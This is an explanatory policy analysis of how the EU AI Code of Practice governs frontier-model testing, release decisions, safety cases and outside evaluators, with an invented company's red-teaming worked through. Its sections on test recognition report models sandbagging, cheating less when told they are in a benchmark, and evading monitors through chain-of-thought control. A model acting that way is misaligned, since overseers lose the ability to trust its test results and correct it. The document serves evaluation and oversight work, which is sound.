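A Model Report must describe the access and resources that the testers had, whether they worked for the company or outside it. Outside evaluators can instead send this information directly to the AI Office. Appendix 3.4 sets out what testers should have:

- Expertise: the team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a PhD or equivalent experience, a published or widely used test of the tester's own design, or three years' work in a relevant field.
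- Access: testers get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and data from inside the model.
- Information: this includes the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, as appropriate.
- Computing power, staff and engineering help: there must be enough to repeat runs and find bugs or refusals that lower the scores.
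- Time: at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods.

The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum. They cover designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results, so a team with a ready-made test may need less time with the model. SecureBio had two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter on biological content switched off. Apollo had three days to test Astra, but only two days of fast access to a version whose chain of thought it could read. Neither period alone shows that anyone broke the Code, but Apollo cited its limited testing time as a reason to give its results little weight. A Report that recorded preparation, access and analysis time separately would make such cases much easier to judge.

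### A red-teaming exercise from plan to file

Halden, the invented company with the June 2027 release date, wants to know whether H1's safeguards would stop criminals from using the model to break into company networks. In March it writes a scenario in which the attackers are five competent programmers, none of them a specialist in finding software flaws, who can buy accounts but cannot retrain the model. Halden also decides in advance that it will accept the safeguards only if it can be 95 percent confident that such a group would succeed in fewer than 5 percent of tasks.

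The testers start on 5 April and have 20 business days. They first give 40 tasks to a version of H1 without refusal training or filters, and it completes 26. They then attack the version Halden plans to release, with up to 25 attempts per task, and get a working attack on six of the 40, which is enough to fail the test Halden set for itself.

Halden improves the filter, and the testers return in May. They write new attacks for new tasks of similar difficulty, because repeating the six successful attacks would show only whether Halden had blocked those six. To show that the true success rate is below 5 percent, Halden needs at least 59 tasks without a success, since 40 would still be compatible with a rate of about 7 percent. The testers run 60 tasks and no attack succeeds, which puts the upper limit just under 5 percent.

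Halden could truthfully summarise all this as "expert red-teamers found no way past our cyber safeguards". The file needs far more than that.

| What Halden records | What readers could not judge without it |
|---|---|
| The scenario, and what the attackers can and cannot do | Whether the testers tried as hard as the likely attackers would |
| The exact versions of H1 and its filter | Whether the result applies to the product on sale |
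| 26 of 40 tasks completed without safeguards | Whether the safeguards stopped the attacks or H1 lacked the skill |
| The criterion, with its date in March | Whether Halden moved the bar after seeing the results |
| Up to 25 attempts per task, and what counted as success | Whether the attacks failed because the testers gave up early |
| Six successes in April, the change to the filter, and none in 60 new tasks in May | Whether the safeguards had failed before, and whether the fix works on new attacks |
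| The testers' experience, access and working days | Whether a stronger team would have got through |
| Five random samples from each round, plus the six successful attacks | Whether Halden scored the attempts correctly |

The result without safeguards is the easiest of these to leave out, and perhaps the most important. If H1 had completed none of the 40 tasks even without safeguards, its clean record in May would not be evidence that the filter works. The filter might fail as soon as Halden released a more capable model behind it.

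### How fully developers report their tests

The most detailed public yardstick covers only chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to;
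- how the developer built and scored the test;
- elicitation;
- the model's performance;
- the human or other baseline;
- the interpretation of the results.

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing otherwise. The information must be in the report itself, so a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper does not count. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing points if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement.

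Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

Even so, the gaps were large. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best in the Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. Judged by the best example of each criterion in any of the three reports, the developers fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight and did not meet the other seven. No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion.

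The comparison covers only three reports, all published before STREAM and the Code's final text. It still helps in judging the Code, because Measure 7.3 requires two things all three reports lacked: samples and a description of elicitation. The AI Office should therefore be getting better records than the public had in 2025, but outsiders cannot confirm this while the Model Reports remain confidential.

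Other developers published far less at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven companies. For biological and chemical risks, it credited Anthropic with more than ten evaluations and a high level of detail, and found nothing from DeepSeek. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A November edition from the institute also looked at whether companies had tested the version they released. Anthropic had tested the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for chemical risks.

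Proposals for a better format differ mainly in length. *EvalCards* (2025) argues for short reports that are easy to write, read and find, with a simple table of who tested which risk and what they found. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a technical annex with the prompts, scaffolding and scoring criteria for every test. A company could refer back to a recent, expensive study that is still valid, but would have to report in more depth after a big jump in capability. The two formats would work well together, with a short public card for most readers and a full annex for the AI Office.

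A reporting format cannot guarantee a good test. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a report can meet every criterion while describing a badly flawed test. Simple counts are even weaker evidence of test quality. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) catalogues 35 developers with the number of models and benchmarks for each, which helps users find results but does not show how well anyone ran the tests. STREAM also excludes red-teaming, where the skill of the testers matters more and a standard would be especially useful.

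### Models that recognise tests

A complete record can still mislead if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid losing capabilities (*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*).

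The Code's definition of deception includes a model underperforming when it detects an evaluation, and Appendix 3.2 requires testers to minimise the risk of this with state-of-the-art techniques. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk also includes a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated. The Code does not expressly require companies to report how often a model recognised its tests. But the Model Report must contain "any information relevant to understanding" the results of the risk analysis, which surely includes a high rate of recognition.

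Developers have for some time disclosed signs that their models recognise tests. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Apollo could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to test recognition. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's chain of thought showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 percent of cases, against 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate was 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given the frequent recognition and the limited time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

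OpenAI also checked whether test recognition explained its own results. Across all replayed tasks, Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57 percent fewer. This check is useful only if models write down what they suspect. The same system card reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and, when told to sandbag, can avoid detection by OpenAI's monitors.

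To check whether a model recognizes tests, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often the model mentions a test unprompted, and separately asks it to tell test records from real ones. A model might do well at the second task without ever raising the subject itself. The case study adds that some recognition may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to a model.

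A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less if it does not change the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behave much the same after saying that they are in a test. But in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and used a single line in one artificial environment, but it suggests that findings about older models may not hold for newer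 ones.

Even a detailed disclosure can leave out how test recognition changed a model's behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, data from inside the model linked test recognition to a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card offers little or no estimate of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know that the results may be off but cannot correct for it.

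The remedy is to run the same tasks with and without clues that they are a test, and to put both results in the file. About 30 runs of each kind would usually reveal a drop from 34 to 7 percent, but an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 57 to 53 percent would require about 2,400 runs of each kind. The AI Office could reasonably expect the smaller experiment for every important test of a model's behaviour, and the larger one only where a few percentage points would change the decision to release.

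## How the decision to release a model must be justified

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory can go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if it has concluded that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Neither the AI Act nor the Code fixes how much risk is acceptable, so each company sets its own limit and must argue in writing that the model stays within it.

### Which risks, and how they could happen

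Besides the four specified risks, the company lists others that the model could pose (Measure 2.1). Samwald and colleagues give examples such as major accidents, harm to public mental health, and the concentration of power.

A further risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products that use the model. Ordinary spam probably would not count, because much weaker models can write it. The company also considers whether the harm could happen too fast for anyone to respond, set off other harms or become irreversible.

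For each remaining risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about (Measure 2.2). Their number and detail only have to be "appropriate", so the company has a lot of discretion, and nobody is likely to test for a scenario it leaves out. Halden's scenario of five programmers with paid accounts covers ordinary criminals, but Halden needs separate scenarios for a foreign intelligence service stealing H1 and for H1 attacking outside systems unprompted, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of the UK AI Security Institute's exercises.

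### From a scenario to an estimate

In risk modelling (Measure 3.3), the company traces the steps from the model to the harm. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm is (Measure 3.4).

Halden expects about 200 criminal groups a year to try to use H1 against a company. In its red-teaming, H1 completed 65 percent of the tasks without safeguards, and with the improved filter the upper limit on successful attacks was about 5 percent. From past incidents, Halden assumes that 2 percent of successful attacks would cause a large-scale disruption. It multiplies the three numbers:

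- without safeguards, 200 × 0.65 × 0.02 = 2.6 large disruptions a year;
- with the filter, 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

The second figure is somewhat cautious, since no attack in the final round of tests succeeded. Even so, "no way past our cyber safeguards" sounds much safer than "up to one large disruption every five years", although both descriptions are based on the same 60 tasks.

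Only the middle number in each line comes from tests of H1. If 2,000 groups tried instead of 200, the filtered model could contribute to two large disruptions a year. Halden therefore needs evidence for the other numbers, such as incident databases, market analysis and expert interviews, which Measure 3.1 requires it to gather.

### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires the company to define risk tiers by what a model can do, though the company may add other criteria, such as the model's tendencies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If a model reaches the top tier, the company therefore has to define a higher one, and it will already know the model's scores when it does.

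A company must use tiers for the four specified risks. It therefore has to define a measurable level of capability even for harmful manipulation, which is much harder to score than a hacking exercise. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

When a model reaches a tier, the company needs the safeguards its Framework attaches to that tier and has to show that they are enough. Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make the risk unacceptable.

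Before comparing a model with a tier, the company adds a safety margin. The margin must account for possible errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model's abilities, and the chance that safeguards fail. The Code also mentions the accuracy of past similar assessments, so a company that has underestimated two models in a row should probably use a wider margin for the next.

Under Halden's Framework, a model reaches a cyber tier when it solves 50 percent of a set of expert tasks. Each task would take a specialist several days and is harder than those Halden's red-teamers use later. In early March, H1 without safeguards solves 38 of the 100 tasks. Halden's previous model gained 10 points on similar tasks in the year after its release, as users built better tools for it, so Halden allows for the same gain with H1.

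| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 38 / 100 | 38% |
| Sampling error | 1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) | + 9.5 points |
| Better tools | Gain of the previous model | + 10 points |
| Score to compare with the tier | 38 + 9.5 + 10 | 57.5% |

Halden must treat H1 as having reached the tier, although the model solved well under half of the tasks. Halden can add the safeguards or hold the model back. It chooses the safeguards, so its red-teamers spend April and May attacking the filter.

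The total would be over the tier even if Halden treated the two errors as independent instead of adding both allowances in full. The errors are unlikely to be at their worst together, but the combined margin would still be √(9.5² + 10²) ≈ 13.8 points, which brings the total to 51.8 percent. A bigger test would help only if it had about 2,300 tasks or more. The 10 points for better tools already bring H1 to 48 percent, so the sampling error would have to be below the remaining two points.

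Companies can also build caution into the score. When Astra refused a task in certain capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success. Martino Lena points out that this seemingly technical detail is a choice about whether to risk overstating a capability or missing it. The choice seems sensible, but a reader who doesn't know about it could misjudge how much margin the company has left.

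### Going ahead, and the reasons on file

A company that finds the risks unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, must act before proceeding (Measure 4.2). It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may also have to restrict or withhold the model, or recall one already on sale.

Suppose that Halden's Framework also limits large disruptions to one in 20 years. Halden's estimate of one in five years is above that limit, even with the better filter. Halden therefore lets H1 connect to outside networks only for customers whose identity it has checked. It expects this to reduce the number of criminal groups that could use H1 for an attack from 200 to about 20, which lowers the estimate to one large disruption in 50 years.

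A signatory that withholds a model from the public still needs to assess the model's use inside the company, because the Code's condition also covers development and use. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it did not plan to release and that appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

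When a company justifies its decision in the Model Report (Measure 7.2), it must give details of its safety margins, state whether external evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Halden could write "anyone publishes a method that gets past the filter on one of our 60 test tasks". If that happened, Halden would have grounds to update its Report, and the AI Office could check whether it had done so. A vague condition, such as "a material change in circumstances", would rarely force a company to do anything.

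### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to the claim that a risk is acceptable. Operators of hazardous plants have long used similar arguments. Measure 7.2 doesn't use the term, but a good safety case would provide most of what it asks for. For cyber offence, the core of Halden's case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
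| Criminals rarely get past the filter | No successful attack on 60 new tasks | A new jailbreak, or attackers who make thousands of attempts |
| The filter runs wherever outsiders use H1 | A check of every route to the model | A partner or contractor with an unfiltered version |
| Few criminal groups can connect H1 to outside networks | Trials of the identity checks with false documents | Approved accounts on sale to criminals |
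| Nobody can copy H1 and remove the filter | An outside security review | A theft or leak of the model |

A list of test results might contain only the evidence in the first row. Even a perfect score on those tests would do little to justify releasing the model if one of the other claims were false.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not covered these chats for eleven months, until April 2026. More thorough testing of the filters would not have revealed the gap, because they were not running on those chats, but a safety case that had to show where the filters were running might have.

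A safety case can mislead because its writers usually know which conclusion they want, and a well-organised argument can make thin evidence look stronger than it is. But the structure also lets a reviewer challenge one step at a time. METR (2026), for example, agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI make the argument

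Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases. When Anthropic published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it said that for more capable future models its policy required "an affirmative case". Such a case would identify the most relevant risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced those risks "to acceptable levels".

For each path to catastrophe in the pilot, Anthropic (2025) stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its goals and tendencies, or the company's chances of detecting dangerous behaviour. Some of the evidence was strongly reassuring about plans that require long, reliable and undetected work but less so about a single harmful act, a difference that a table of scores would not have shown.

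Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) breaks its argument about sabotage into numbered claims. It starts with what to expect based on earlier models and training incentives, then turns to tests of the models' alignment. In a separate report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Axios reported that by August Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

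The August report also covered the risk that models could automate research and development. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached its threshold for further safeguards, but it was less confident than before because the models were approaching the top scores on its most concrete tests. This seriously weakens any argument based on tiers, because once a test can no longer measure improvement, it can't show how far a model is below the next tier. The company then needs a harder test or a much wider margin.

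OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depends more on safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It began to prepare for the danger while still uncertain, and confirmed that Astra had reached that level when it released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a suitably equipped Astra can discover unknown weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each stage.

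OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release and restricted the most advanced cyber functions. It planned to offer them first to a group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the Code, restricting access can make a risk acceptable, but the company then relies on having chosen its users well. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations cover trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary releases. The paper is about biology, but the same gap would matter for a hacking tool.

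Another part of OpenAI's argument looks weaker. According to Martino Lena, the company reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway. It treated Astra's alignment as the main safeguard and promised not to accept any further loss of monitorability. Apollo Research tested Astra's alignment before the release, but gave its own results little weight because the model so often recognised the tests. Good alignment may well be the best protection against misbehaviour, but the evidence for Astra's alignment was uncertain just as monitoring, the backup, was becoming less reliable.

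### Words or numbers

The Code lets companies express a risk estimate in words, numbers or both. "Moderate" is enough, and so is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A company can therefore compare its model with a measurable tier and still report the resulting risk only in words.

Anthropic's ratings show how adjectives can leave the size of a risk unclear. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", but the detailed section had described it as "very low". Two months later, the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low". Unless it defines these words, readers can't tell whether such a change means that the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

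Verbal ratings are also hard to combine, and Measure 4.1 requires a judgement on the overall risk as well as on each separate one. If four independent risks each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9 percent. Four ratings of "low" don't provide the numbers needed for this calculation.

The case against numerical risk estimates is that there are few past events to base them on. Halden's figure of 200 criminal groups could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a company under pressure could adjust such a figure until it got the answer it wanted. For loss of control, it is hard even to know which probabilities to multiply. A precise result might mislead managers into thinking they understand the danger.

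This is a good argument against single figures but a weaker one against ranges with stated assumptions. Halden can compare its forecast with the number of groups it catches in the first year, whereas hardly any result would prove "unlikely" wrong. A company should give a range when it can measure or count the main steps. Otherwise, words are more honest, provided the company defines them, for example by stating that "low" means a 0.1 to 1 percent chance per year.

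### Companies write their own criteria

The main objection to this system is that companies decide what they must prove. If Halden had set its tier at 60 percent instead of 50, H1's adjusted score of 57.5 percent would have been below it, and the Framework would not have required the extra safeguards. Halden could also have avoided them by using harder tasks. GovAI makes a related complaint about biological risks, where companies have "considerable discretion" and use such different methods and baselines that their results are hard to compare.

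There are practical reasons for leaving the criteria to companies. They know their models best, and a score written into law could be out of date within months. Even Martino Lena, a critic of the current arrangement, thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. But a company that gains from a release has an interest in a lenient limit, so whether the arrangement works depends largely on what restrains the company.

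One restraint on companies is that they must justify their criteria. Halden must explain in its Framework why 50 percent is low enough, perhaps with a study showing that amateurs who used a model at that level performed about as well as professionals. CSET considers the chapter's risk-management process far more demanding than industry practice was when the Code appeared. But as Martino Lena points out, companies still have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. The AI Office can dispute the specifics of a poor justification, but it has no fixed standard by which to reject it.

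The Code also requires companies to work at the "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, a higher standard than "best practice", which is what providers of these models generally accept. A company therefore can't defend an outdated test by saying its rivals use it too.

The state-of-the-art standard covers the Framework as a whole, the model evaluations and the methods of modelling and estimating risk. The tiers and the safety margin only have to be "appropriate", which under the Code's definition can mean following best practice, although a recital adds that appropriate measures will "often" have to be state of the art. Even when they do, the standard is much better suited to measuring risk than to setting the limit, because research can improve Halden's estimate of how many disruptions H1 would cause but can't determine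 how many disruptions Europeans should have to tolerate.

That leaves the regulator, the AI Office, which sees every signatory's Framework and has already objected to one kind of criterion. Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might change its safety approach because competitors have released capable but potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little danger. But if every company had such a clause, one reckless release could loosen the limits at all the others. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

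The AI Office has since gained the power to enforce the rules, and Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk. But it doesn't approve models in advance, so it may learn of a lenient tier only after the model is on sale.

The AI Office could reduce this problem by publishing reference points, such as a shared set of cyber tasks and the score at which it would normally expect stronger safeguards. Companies could still choose a different tier, but would have to explain why theirs was just as safe. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's lead drafters asked for continuing guidance of broadly this kind and for reviews of the chapter about every two years. The reference points would need more frequent updates, because a two-year-old cyber test would probably be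 so easy that it could not distinguish between the latest models.

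## Checks by internal auditors and outside evaluators

A company that sets its own limits can misapply them, so people who did not build the model need to check its work. The Code provides for checks by company staff and tests by outsiders, but not for an independent audit.

### Four responsibilities inside the company

Under Measure 8.1, a company may divide responsibility for systemic risk to suit its own structure. Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that counts as satisfying the measure, as long as it is appropriate for the risks. The table shows this arrangement at Halden, the invented company whose testers got past H1's cyber safeguards in April 2027.

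| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do about the failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Ask whether the June release is still realistic |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Improve the filter and arrange a second round of tests |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer | Make sure the second round uses the limit set in March |
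| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Tell the board whether these procedures worked |

The executives who own the risk can fix a filter or postpone a launch, but they also have the most to gain from releasing on time. The executive who monitors them must therefore not be responsible for research, products or any other core business that creates the risk. The Code requires this separation explicitly only for the monitoring role, but it matters just as much for assurance, because an internal auditor who reported to the head of research would be slow to tell the board about that person's shortcuts.

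Halden's internal auditor can check, without knowing how to hack, that the 5 percent limit dates from March, that the 60 tasks in May were new, and that the filter used in the tests is the one running in the product. But the auditor is a Halden employee who reports to Halden's board, and the AI Office might never hear the result.

The Code does not specify how much auditing is required. Internal assurance must be "appropriate", with outside help where appropriate. Third-party auditors can hold one of the four responsibilities, but only "if available". In a smaller company, the supervisory board can do the checking itself, for example by approving the yearly assessment of the Framework.

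The October 2026 report on these roles, published by the European Commission, interprets Measure 8.1 based on its wording, related law and its purpose. It then compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into recommended priorities and the checklist. The comparison is sensible because companies in those industries have long had to stop production managers from checking their own work.

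Measure 8.2 has the board oversee whether the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. Auditors, for example, need to see the test logs to check what the testers tell them. Measure 8.3 adds a duty to promote a healthy "risk culture". Its signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report systemic risks to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

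### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 sets a firmer requirement for outside testing than Measure 8.1 does for outside assurance. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any trade secrets they see. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time, on the same terms as its own testers. It may not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without permission, because it could use them to adjust the model to the test.

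The Code makes two exceptions, one for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and one for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If Halden allows another 20 business days for the tests, it has to publish its call by 6 April 2027 to release H1 on 1 June. That schedule leaves no time to negotiate a contract or act on the results.

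A company that cannot find an outside evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain the gap in its Model Report. For H1's cyber tier, Halden might add a few more points to its safety margin. However, a company can make its own search fail by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the offer and the reasons evaluators gave for declining it.

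The rule on security is looser. Appendix 4.5 calls for regular outside reviews of a company's protection against theft if its "internal expertise is inadequate". The company itself decides whether its expertise is adequate, and one with weak security staff may not realize that it isn't.

### Who counts as independent

An independent evaluator does not depend financially, operationally or managerially on the company or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom.

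The Code's definition does not obviously rule out payment. An evaluator could afford to lose a contract with Halden that brought in 3 percent of its income, but not one that brought in 60 percent. The Code sets no threshold for the share of income that makes an evaluator dependent on a client. The definition also omits friendships, shared offices and the hope of a job at the company, although a strict conflict-of-interest policy could cover them.

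### Access after release

Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. The evaluators get the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought, where these exist. The company publishes its criteria for choosing among applicants. It may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without permission.

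The company must also refrain from legal or technical retaliation, such as suing evaluators or cutting off their accounts because of what they found. The protection lasts as long as the evaluators:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and delete any they come across;
- do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
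- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses.

That procedure can delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. If a researcher tells Halden on 1 July 2027 about a way past H1's filter, Halden has until 12 August to repair the filter. After that the researcher can normally publish, whether or not the repair works.

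Without the limit, a company could bury a finding by repeatedly asking for more time. But the limit is part of the rules on access after release, and Appendix 3.5 does not repeat it for evaluators who test a model before release, so their contracts matter a great deal. Under the Code, these evaluators do keep control over publishing their findings when a company attaches their reports to its Model Report.

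None of this is a compliance audit. An outside laboratory that attacks H1 has no reason to ask whether Halden told its board about the failure in April or filed its documents on time. METR has had to correct the impression that it was an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

### Evaluators inside the company

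Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested.

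In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on other companies to do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work under these terms. Six METR staff received Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

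OpenAI followed a month later by making agreements with four organisations, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training.

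| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad: safety commitments, incidents, training and finished models | A separate subject for each, agreed with OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | What each subject needs, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information | OpenAI can ask for it to protect confidential information |
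| Delay | Anthropic has no veto over publication | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators differ from one another. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

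METR can set its own priorities within the training run that it and OpenAI have agreed on. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them, and Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work. Such work may well be useful, but it provides more advice than scrutiny, because the company is hiring specialists to help debug its models.

Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can see raw chains of thought, records of earlier tests and the documents that make up OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

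Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since the main argument for embedding evaluators is that the worst dangers may arise before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. This is similar to the external assurance in Measure 8.1, which goes to a supervisory board or another independent body. The findings could help the board control its executives, but outsiders will not know whether the board acted on them.

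Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as credible and voluntary, but argues that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He seems to be right, at least about access, since Transluce states that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. One advantage of OpenAI's narrower subjects is that readers can see in advance what each assessor should report on, and will notice if the answer is missing.

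### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR published a review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, but had done the work under older, weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes the work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

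The section under review concerns models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harmful work without someone noticing. Others are that severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026.

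Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this conclusion was correct, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

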